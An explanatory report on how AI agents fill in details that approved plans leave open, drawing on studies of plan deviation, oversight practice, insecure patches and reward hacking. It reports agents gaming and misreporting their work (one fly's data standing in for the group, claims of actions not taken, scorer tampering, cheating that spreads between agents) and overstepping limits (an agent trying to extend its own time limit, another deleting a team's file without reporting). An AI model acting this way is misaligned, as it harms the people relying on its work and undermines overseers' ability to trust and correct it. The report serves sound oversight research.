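# Harms in the details an AI chooses after people approve its plan

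## What people approve and what the AI decides

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, programs, websites and accounts. A person gives the agent a goal, often reads and approves a plan that describes the work before it begins, and then lets the agent carry it out. A five-line plan may lead to several hundred actions, which involve choices the plan did not settle, such as which file to change, which supplier to pay, how much to pay and in what currency, and whether to run the tests first. An execution detail is any such choice. Most execution details are harmless, and an agent would be of little use to someone who had to settle them all in advance. But some do damage, and the person who approved the plan has usually never seen them. Someone then has to decide how many of these unapproved details to check, and how.

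### From a goal to an action

Inside an agent, a language model interprets and plans, and ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe a loop in which the model infers a next step, the harness calls a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to pick its next step. The harness also holds the permissions, spending limits and approval prompts, so two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently.

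The model normally writes the plan early in this loop, before it has processed most of the error messages, search results and file contents that will shape its later choices. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does. The agent can misread the goal when it writes the plan, or it can write a sound plan and execute it incorrectly.

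Passi and Singh also distinguish delegating an action, which means handing over the performance of a task, from delegating discretion, which means handing over the judgment about what procedure to follow. A payroll program that pays a fixed list of people on a fixed day has no discretion. An agent told to "settle the outstanding invoices" needs some, because it must decide which invoices count as outstanding and what to do about the disputed ones. People take back some of that discretion when they approve a plan, and how much depends on how specific the plan is.

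A person can oversee an agent when setting its instructions and permissions, when reviewing its plan, while it works, and when checking its output. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found some oversight at all four stages, but very unevenly spread. The developers wrote instructions, drafted plans with their agents and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched an agent work. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, so they read the plan instead of the code. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews show that skilled people have this habit but not how common it is.

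Products also differ in when they ask for approval. Some ask at every tool call. Others ask once, about the whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that stops at the plan and again when it submits its finished code changes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another common arrangement, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it halt and ask.

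When a plan is the main thing a person approves, it matters how closely the agent follows it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The software did not enforce this plan, and the researchers call such a plan "only advisory". GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproducing test. DeepSeek-V3 often left out phases or did them in the wrong order. Devstral-small followed the order but added steps. When the researchers changed the plan to put the reproducing test after the patch, Devstral-small still wrote it before the patch. Repeating the plan to the model every five steps reduced the violations, which fits the researchers' suspicion that a plan loses influence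 as more text follows it.

These were older models, two of them small, and current ones may well keep to a plan better. Departing from a plan also isn't always a fault. Devstral-small's extra steps included running the project's existing tests, which a careful developer would want. In a few cases, a model with no plan fixed a bug it had failed to fix under the standard plan, because the plan had led it to write a wrong test and then try to make the code pass it. Someone deciding what to check can't tell from an approved plan how the agent will fill in what the plan left open, or whether it will do what the plan settled.

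### One fly for the whole group

The laboratory that Passi and Singh observed tests agents on ordinary research tasks. For one task, experimenters had filmed fruit flies while a small LED light shining on them went on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' movement in the frames with the light on and the frames with the light off.

Tracking software estimates each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent was supposed to compute each fly's average speed with the light on and with the light off, average those values across the group, and write a short summary. It produced a tidy file with values within the laboratory's tolerance for a correct answer, and the scientists at first believed that it had succeeded.

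When the researchers went back over the steps, they found that the agent had skipped the calculation for each fly. Instead, it had in effect duplicated the data from one fly, which had a heavily labelled track, to stand for all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the on and off values and the difference between them were close enough to pass. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

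The goal was fine here, the expected plan was fine, and so was the number. On another batch of flies the same shortcut could have produced an equally tidy file with a wrong number in it, and even on this batch it threw away the variation between individuals that made the comparison worth doing. This is a silent failure: a result that passes its tests or looks right but is wrong or unsafe. Reading the steps exposed it, and reading worked because the people doing it knew how their field computes a group average. (Agents' logs are long and hard to follow, which is a large part of what such reading costs.)

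The fly case is one anecdote, but the pattern is common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on a benchmark in which the agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy, then examined how each success came about. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the setting, contained at least one breach, such as a forbidden action, a misstated rule, an invented price or a claim to have done something the agent had not done. When the researchers stopped counting these as successes, GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's on the airline tasks fell from 40% to 9%. An AI judge identified the breaches, and the researchers read all 131 suspect airline cases and confirmed about 94% of them. Their count treats a clumsy misstatement of policy the same as a prohibited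 refund, and the models date from 2025, so these percentages should not be taken as the share of harmful work to expect from a current agent.

### Why approving a plan cannot catch a wrong argument

Suppose a company approves an AI agent's plan to find the customers who lost service on 3 August, calculate what each is owed, and issue the refunds. To issue them, the agent calls a refund tool once for each customer, supplying an account number and an amount as the call's arguments, or input values. If the tool expects dollars and the agent supplies the amount in cents, each customer receives 100 times what they are owed. The approved plan is the same whether or not the agent makes this mistake.

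The amounts depend on what the agent finds in the earlier steps, so they did not exist when the person approved the plan, and reading it carefully would not help. The person could demand a plan that lists every argument, but then the agent would have to do most of the work first and hold it for inspection, and the person would be reviewing the work itself rather than a plan.

The tool may not detect the error either. It typically checks the form of a call, such as whether the amount is a number, but Zhu and Cai point out that an argument can be valid in form and wrong in meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list calls to real tools with incorrect parameters among the errors that look plausible and are hard to verify. A value can also become wrong after the model produces it. A layer of code between the model's call and the program that executes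 it fills in defaults and rewrites arguments. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) documents calls that meet every formal requirement but execute the wrong operation because this layer changed what a value meant. In a related fault, a web agent submitted an unfilled placeholder as its answer.

Asking for approval at every tool call gives people more control over the details of each call, but not always enough. Several products tie approval to the tool rather than the exact command, so a "yes" to the refund tool can cover whatever amount the AI then chooses.

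A less obvious example comes from Passi and Singh's laboratory, where some analyses pass data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that doesn't correct for the difference shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement. Hardly anyone would think to write the counting convention into a plan.

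### Five kinds of failure

Harmful execution details differ in what went wrong between the plan and the action, and this affects who or what can detect them. The grouping below is a working one, not a standard taxonomy, and an incident can fall under more than one heading.

1. A safeguard left out: a coding agent patches a bug but skips the test that its plan included.
2. A different meaning substituted: the speed of one fly stands in for the average of the group.
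3. Authority exceeded: the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, overran the time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit.
4. A limit missing: an agent with the job of restocking a warehouse has no ceiling on quantity and orders ten years' supply, the kind of omission that has cost automated trading firms dearly.
5. Many harmless items that add up to harm: an agent places forty orders, each just below the sum that needs a manager's signature, and together they exhaust the budget.

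A missing limit is the easiest of these to find early, because people can ask before the agent starts what the largest order it could place is. A skipped test leaves no sign in the output, since a good patch looks the same whether or not it was tested, so people find the omission only by comparing the log with the plan. Spotting a substituted meaning takes a person, or a very good automatic reviewer, who knows what the goal meant in that line of work.

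Comparing an AI's actions with a list of permissions is often enough to show whether it exceeded its authority, and software can do this. A hard limit is a bound on price, quantity, access or speed that the system enforces and nobody can override. The AI Scientist's time limit was weak because the agent could try to rewrite it, and a limit the agent can edit is not a hard limit.

Harm by accumulation is hard to catch with any method that checks one item at a time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) show in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that steps which each look permissible can together break an instruction the user gave at the start. A manager could read all forty orders in the example above, find each one reasonable, and approve them all.

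### Terms for checking the work

The rest of this report refers to three methods of checking. In a full review, a person examines every execution detail, or every item of output, before it takes effect. In a sample audit, a person examines a chosen share of the items closely and draws a conclusion about the rest. An automatic check is a test, a fixed limit or an AI reviewer that the system applies to every action without a person looking. The laboratory's tolerance threshold was an automatic check, and it did not catch the fly shortcut.

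How well any of these works depends on the fault rate, which is the share of items that contain a harmful detail, and the detection rate, which is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a faulty item notices the fault. If 1,000 purchase orders have a fault rate of 2% and the reviewer has a detection rate of 70%, a full review should stop about 14 of the 20 faulty orders and let six through. A sample audit of 100 orders will contain two faulty ones on average, and the reviewer will notice an average of 1.4 of them. The audit therefore stops very few faulty orders directly, but its results can be used to estimate how many of the other 900 are faulty.

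That estimate needs a correction which is easy to forget. The share of items in which a reviewer finds a fault is, leaving false alarms aside, the fault rate multiplied by the detection rate:

share found faulty = fault rate × detection rate

In the example this comes to 1.4%, and reporting that as the fault rate understates it by almost a third. The same correction applies to a full review, where people are perhaps more likely to forget it because, after reading everything, they feel they have found every fault.

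Neither rate is constant. The fault rate depends on what counts as an item. If a change to ten files contains one bad line, the fault rate is 10% when counted by file and 100% when counted by change. The detection rate depends on the kind of fault and on what the reviewer can see. For the fly shortcut, it was zero for anyone who looked only at the output file and much higher for a biologist who could see the steps.

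## Finding what an approved plan leaves open

A person who reads a plan before approving it can settle many execution details in advance, which leaves fewer to check in the agent's work afterwards. They first list the choices the plan doesn't settle and mark those that could cause harm. They leave the unmarked choices to the agent, and for each marked one they either write the value into the plan, set a hard limit, or require the agent to stop and ask.

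### Listing the open choices

Listing is the hardest step, because a missing line does not stand out on the page. It helps to go through the plan with a fixed set of questions:

- Defaults: what value will a tool use if the agent supplies none, such as a currency or a time zone?
- Excluded data: which records will the agent skip, and will anyone find out?
- Thresholds: what number turns "large", "late" or "suspicious" into a decision?
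- Behaviour after an error: will the agent retry, skip or stop, and could a retry do the same thing twice?
- Permissions: what could the agent do with its access besides this task?
- Quantities: how much each time, and how much in total?
- Counterparties: whom may the agent pay, write to or buy from?

Small omissions of this sort can overturn a result. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI reviewers that look for unstated requirements. One of its examples is a test whose instructions omit how to score unanswered questions. The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of the models tested. In another example, an agent drops incomplete records, which changes the population the analysis is about.

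Plans tend to be least complete towards the end, where they cover constraints and validation. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what coding agents work out before they write code with a validated list of what they should have worked out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Two other agents scored lower, and their coverage fell in the same order. Someone with ten minutes to review a plan should probably spend most of that time on constraints and validation.

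Vague words are also worth checking. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from complete task descriptions. The agent sometimes noticed the gap when a detail was deleted outright, but often made a confident wrong assumption when the detail was replaced with a phrase like "the file" or "an appropriate color".

Another way to find open choices is to have the agent do a small version of the task several times and compare the results. Wherever the versions differ, the plan left something open. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an earlier system that turns such differences between programs into questions for the user, and reports that the system asks many unnecessary ones. Missing a necessary question seems more worrying, since several runs of one model may share the same wrong default and so show no difference.

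### Marking and settling them

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) contains a prompt for agents that works equally well as a test for people to apply. For each open choice, the agent must consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has a specific intent they failed to communicate. If any valid option would do, the choice can stay open.

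Pu and colleagues rank missing details with a score:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Criticality is how likely the task is to fail without the detail, and guessability is how well the agent could infer it. Each takes the value 0, 0.5 or 1. The score works for its original purpose of choosing details to remove from a benchmark, but it can mislead someone trying to prevent harm. For example, an agent will nearly always guess that a refund goes back to the card that paid, so guessability is 1 and the priority is 0. But a persuasive email from a fraudster could still change where the money goes. When a wrong guess would be expensive or irreversible, it is safer to rank details by harm alone.

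Fixing suits a choice whose right value the person already knows. Bounding suits a value that depends on what the agent will find, such as an amount. Asking suits rare cases that need judgment. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the personal agent OpenClaw, describes a user who kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human", and stepped in only for that decision. Requests annoyed users when they covered a step the users had already approved or appeared where the users could not answer them. On one user's machine, the approval dialogs never appeared. A rule that requires asking should therefore specify who answers, through which channel, and what the agent does while it waits.

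People are not especially good at writing limits for agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for 113 participants and reports that policies people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreach at the time. Anyone who writes limits into a plan would do well to test them first on a few actions the limits should block.

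### Why an omitted variable can move to a harmful value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows conditions under which whatever a plan omits comes out as badly as it can, rather than about average as one might expect.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint limits which states are possible. It tightens as any attribute rises, so the attributes compete for the same resources. Each attribute k cannot fall below a floor, b_k. The person gives the agent a proxy, a stand-in goal that depends on only J of the L attributes. The agent raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

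Their first theorem concerns the case where the world settles into some final state s\*:

s\*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the proxy omits

Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor in the final state. The agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and so improve its score, which means the state was not final. This requires no malice or error, because lowering the omitted attribute frees resources without reducing the agent's score.

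Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, for example, that these two start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. Someone who checked only this far would have seen steady improvement. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

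The second theorem describes how bad the outcome can get. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Then, for any utility level u, however low, completely optimising any incomplete proxy reduces utility to u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The compactness assumption is also necessary for this result. The condition about the floor matters most in practice, because people can raise the floor by setting a hard limit.

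The model fits current agents only in part. Its agent pursues one fixed objective to the limit, while most current agents finish a task and stop. Its agent also knows nothing about what the person wants beyond the proxy, while a language model has learned a lot about what people usually want. And many open choices involve no tradeoff. For example, an agent can write a friendly email instead of a curt one without giving up anything else. For those choices, it is more reasonable to expect a sensible or random default.

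This applies more closely when a plan gives the agent a number to improve and many attempts at it, such as the lowest price, the shortest waiting time or the most tests passed. For each open choice, it helps to ask whether taking it to an extreme would make the stated target look better. If so, the choice needs a limit, even if the agent has handled it sensibly so far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. The equivalent line in a plan is "change nothing that this plan does not mention", though they concede that it is difficult to hold a large and unknown set of things constant. The second is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This helps if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the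 person revises the proxy. If the agent may waste resources, the best guarantee against the worst case is to switch it off at once.

### Whether agents ask or assume

A person could skip much of this listing if agents reliably noticed gaps and asked about them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 500 real software issues. For each issue, a language model wrote a shortened version without the important details, and another model played a user who knew the full version. The agent received one of the two versions at random and could ask questions.

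The models almost never asked questions without explicit encouragement. When told that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing in 44% of the cases with missing information. When told that questions were critical to success, it still failed to ask in 18% of those cases, though it asked needlessly in only 3% of the complete cases. Qwen 3 Coder, which has similar coding ability, never asked under any wording. In a separate experiment, the researchers made asking compulsory, and all six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full information. The simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one, but the shortened issues also lacked more information than most real ones do, so the gaps the models missed were fairly obvious.

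Having a separate agent look for gaps helps. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the underspecified issues, against 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports solve rates of 54.8% with no questions and 70.4% with complete instructions. It also reports that the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, after it had committed to an approach, while the pair asked mostly in the early and middle stages.

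These models are no longer the newest, but the problem seems to persist. *CONTRA*, from October 2026, reports that methods that let the model decide when to ask often miss necessary questions, and that its own method finds more of them than Claude Code does.

Agents also seldom ask about missing details in work outside programming. *π-Bench* (2026) gives personal assistant agents 100 tasks from five simulated users, including a pharmacist, a law trainee and a financier. Each task has hidden requirements that the opening request omits but that the agent could infer from earlier sessions and files, or learn by asking. Across nine models, the agents met 44% to 63% of these requirements without asking or being told. They drew out only 8% to 12% with a question, and the simulated user had to volunteer the remaining 26% to 47%.

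That last share is the worrying one for anyone who approves a plan and leaves, because they won't be there to supply what the agent missed. The simulated user stayed and did supply it, so the finished work could still be good. When agents prepared legal matters to hand over to a colleague, they met 84% of the checklist for the finished work but dealt with only 38% of the hidden requirements on their own initiative.

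Pu and colleagues measured how much such gaps lower success rates when nobody fills them. They used tool-use tasks and counted a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all the complete tasks, on 60.5% after they removed one detail, and on 38.7% after they removed two. Giving the model the option to ask raised these last two rates by 13 and 42 percentage points respectively. They deliberately chose many removals that caused failure, so these drops overstate the effect of an average omission.

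Telling an agent to ask when something is unclear gives weak protection, because the agent must first notice that it is unclear. A specific rule such as "Ask before any refund above $200" doesn't depend on the agent noticing ambiguity, and software can enforce it.

### What people change when they review a plan

Human reviewers miss gaps as well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent in a simulated environment for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both and some neither. Three of the six plans contained flaws.

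For each flawed plan, between 79% and 97% of the people who could read but not edit it expected a correct outcome. Editing did not make people's trust more accurate, and on average it made the plans slightly worse, mainly because people changed plans that were already right. On an alarm-setting task with a perfect plan, the agent succeeded 95% of the time with no human involvement and 75% of the time when people could edit only the plan. Editing did help with a currency exchange whose plan combined two transactions in one step. The agent never completed that task from the original plan, but succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases when people could edit it.

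A task involving a trip to Japan best shows the limits of plan review. The plan was perfect, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of the fully automatic runs succeeded. When people could correct the agent's actions, 23% succeeded. Across all six tasks, accuracy was 56% when people were involved in both stages and 54% when they were involved in neither, a difference too small to count as an effect. The people involved also reported a heavier mental load. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its error rates are out of date, but people may still be as ready to trust a plausible plan as the participants were.

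Showing people the agent's assumptions is also not enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A reader can look through a list of assumptions and change nothing, which is a reason to make each marked choice end in a written value, a limit or a question.

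### A refund service

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle its refunds, and the agent proposes this plan (an invented one, shortened here):

1. Read new refund requests every hour.
2. Find the order and compare the request with the refund policy.
3. Approve requests that meet the policy and decline the others.
4. Pay approved refunds through the payment provider.
5. Email the customer and record the result.
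6. Retry any step that fails.
7. Keep the average time to a decision under four hours.

The plan is well written, and many managers would approve it. The questions above reveal at least ten choices it leaves open. The table sorts these from most to least harmful.

| Open choice | What could go wrong | What the shop decides |
|---|---|---|
| Largest refund, and largest total per day | A wrong unit or a repeated error drains the account | Bound: $200 each and $5,000 a day, enforced by the payment provider |
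| What to do when a payment times out | The payment went through, and the retry pays again | Fix: look up the payment before retrying |
| Where the money goes | A fraudster asks for payment to a new card | Fix: only the card that paid for the order |
| What the agent's payment access allows | The agent sends money to someone who never ordered anything | Bound: access that permits refunds of existing orders only |
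| What to do with a case that needs more than four hours | The agent decides without reading the evidence | Ask: pass it to staff and leave it out of the average |
| Which currency to use | The payment tool assumes dollars for an order in yen | Fix: the currency of the original charge |
| Which requests to skip | Customers who write in another language get no reply | Fix: send these to staff and report the number daily |
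| How much proof of a fault is enough | The agent refuses honest customers or pays false claims | Ask: staff decide disputed claims above $50 |
| Which request to handle first | Some customers wait a little longer | Leave to the agent |
| The tone of the email | A message sounds stiff | Leave to the agent |

The ranking is a judgment, and another shop might well put skipped customers higher. The limits also protect against mistakes elsewhere in the table. For example, if the agent refunded a 10,000-yen order as $10,000, the payment provider would reject the refund.

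The four-hour target deserves the most suspicion because it is the only number in the plan that the agent can improve. Reading evidence takes time, so the agent can lower the average by reading less, and nothing in the plan counteracts this. This matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with care as the omitted attribute. The plan creates no similar pressure on the tone of the email.

### How long the plan has to be

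One objection is that a plan that settled everything would be as long as the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. Economists have long made a similar point about contracts, which leave many situations uncovered partly because thinking them through and drafting clauses costs too much.

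Only consequential choices need settling, and one rule can settle many of them. The $200 limit applies to every refund the shop makes. Adding the shop's eight decisions to its seven-line plan would roughly double the plan's length, but it would still fit on a page. *π-Bench* gives a rough idea of how many choices other work might involve. Its 100 tasks have 524 hidden requirements in total, or about five each, and the pharmacist's tasks have nearly ten each. The benchmark's designers chose which requirements to include, so a real task may have more.

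This reply is mostly right, but it assumes that people can tell which choices matter. Pu and colleagues made 233 incomplete versions of office tasks by removing details from the instructions, and the agents reliably filled the gap in only 15. The researchers had favoured details likely to matter, but these were ordinary phrases that a hurried person could easily leave out. And some choices, like the frame-counting convention in the fly laboratory, are never listed.

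## What goes wrong in code written by agents

Code is probably the easiest kind of agent work to study. Researchers can run the same repair hundreds of times, and public software projects record every change and who made it, so researchers can calculate how often faults occur. They can't calculate a rate from incident reports, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Most of the faults that researchers have counted in agents' code are left-out safeguards and substituted meanings. What they know about exceeded authority and missing limits comes more from incidents.

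### Repairs that left the vulnerability in place

A patch can pass every test and still leave a program open to attack, because tests mostly check that the program does what its users want. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such silent failures. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are software that runs a model as a single agent or as a team of agents with different roles. In 85 tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in 65 it had to repair a known vulnerability from a real open-source project. Twenty of the 1,050 runs produced nothing usable, which left 1,030.

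The researchers first screened the patches automatically, marking a patch as suspect if it passed the available functional tests but either a security scanner reported a severe problem or a risk score crossed a threshold. (The score rises when, for example, text from a user can reach a function that executes commands.) One researcher read all 252 suspects and confirmed 170 as silent failures. The rest were false alarms. A second researcher independently judged 35 cases and reached the same verdict on 28.

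The 170 failures fall into three categories:

- Omission (82 cases, 48%): the agent left out a security measure that the task called for. In one task it had to repair code that built an operating-system command from outside input. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed.
- Introduction (52 cases, 31%): the repair added a vulnerability that the original code did not have. In ten cases the agent wrote a secret, such as a password or signing key, directly into the code, where anyone who can read the code can copy it.
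- Inadequacy (36 cases, 21%): the agent attempted a defence that an attacker can get around. To keep users inside a permitted folder, one agent compared file paths as plain text. That can fail because, for example, "/files-private" begins with "/files" but is a different folder.

Omissions are left-out safeguards. Inadequate defences are closer to a substituted meaning, since something that resembles a security check takes the place of a real one. Inadequate defences also had the highest average risk score, 17.7 against 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. The researchers devised this rough score themselves, but they also worry that a reviewer who sees a half-finished defence may assume the problem is solved. Introductions fit the five kinds of failure less neatly. Many are safeguards missing from files that the agents added along the way. Of the 52 introductions, 32 were in configuration,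 and two frameworks that produce configuration templates alongside the fix accounted for 27.

Bai and colleagues also found that, of the 115 failures by teams of agents, 31 began in the plan and 56 in the design, so about three-quarters were there before any agent wrote the code. In one case, the planning agent split a request into reading a file and formatting the response, but left out the need to keep user-supplied paths inside a safe folder. The coding agent implemented the plan as written, and the reviewing agent checked that the code worked and approved it. A person who approved that plan would have seen two sensible steps. Asking which files the program should refuse to open would have exposed the omission, and it is much easier to think of that question when reading a two-line plan than when reading the finished code.

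The figure of 170 in 1,030, or 17%, is an unreliable estimate of how many agents' patches have hidden vulnerabilities. It could be too high because all the tasks concerned security, and after the first 50 the researchers picked tasks to fill out the patterns they were finding. It could also be too low because they read only the patches that the automatic screen had flagged, so they would have missed any vulnerability that it missed. Every framework also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. The categories will probably remain useful for longer than the percentages, because a test that tries only harmless inputs will pass an insecure patch whichever model wrote it.

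The failures were also clustered. On 26 of the tasks, three or more frameworks left the same type of vulnerability, and these cases make up 107 of the 170 failures. The shared model may explain this, or the tasks themselves may invite the same mistake. Either way, a team should be cautious about treating agreement between two frameworks as independent confirmation if both run on the same model.

### Passing without a proper fix

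Tests can also pass when the agent has fixed only part of the problem or has found a working patch by trial and error. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call these results lucky passes in *AgentLens*, which examines 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software issues with tests.

For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of routes known to work. They labelled every step of a new run as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping, and scored the run on how much of the map it covered and how orderly its progress was. The map never included the run being scored. Of the passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough to count as lucky:

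| What the agent did | Lucky passes | Share of all passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated similar attempts until one worked | 42 | 3.7% |
| Made a partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 | 3.6% |
| Made a short fix and never verified it | 19 | 1.7% |
| Took an unusual but valid route | 15 | 1.3% |
| Explored at great length without focus | 5 | 0.4% |

The 10.7% is therefore not a fault rate, because it includes unusual routes that are valid. Repeated attempts mostly waste time, unless the attempts themselves can do damage. The partial fixes are the most likely to be silent failures, because a partial fix can be mistaken for a complete one. The fixes that nobody verified omit a safeguard, even if the code is right. Software assigned these categories from features of each run, so some of the "partial" fixes may be complete ones that took a shorter path.

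The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, had 18.7%, with a disproportionate number of short, unverified fixes. A team that had decided how much to check based on the older version's behavior would have had to reconsider after upgrading. Ten tasks accounted for 63% of all lucky passes, which suggests that weak tests were partly responsible.

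### How often current agents cheat

An agent may also pass a check by cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the job that the measure was meant to reflect. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. Each model's figure is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

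*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents were counted as cheating if they tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary they should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse when they build their software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The instruction to free up space was reasonable, but it didn't specify whose files the agent could delete, and the agent made the choice that let it finish the task.

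OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. The four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between about 1% and 60% is too large for any plausible error to explain, so the choice of model can matter more than whether a team checks slightly more or less.

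These rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. The scenarios cover more than programming, and a company's own work may give agents more or fewer chances to cheat. Cheating also depends on how people describe success to the agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. Some agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which is very similar to what many teams tell their agents. Of these, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

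Vaid's main result is that cheating spreads. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

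A team that rejects a bad patch but leaves it in a log that its other agents read may get more patches like it. Faults may also be spread unevenly. A batch from cooperating agents could be nearly clean or mostly bad, depending on what the first few agents did, and the fault rate of agents working alone wouldn't predict either result.

### Merged code, compared with people's

Controlled experiments leave out the project's own reviewers, who reject a lot of bad code. Two studies instead look at code that people accepted, using AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project, and merging it means accepting those changes into the main code.

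In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan checked whether anyone reverted (undid) each merged change within 90 days.

| Who wrote the change | Median lines changed | Share merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |
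| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |

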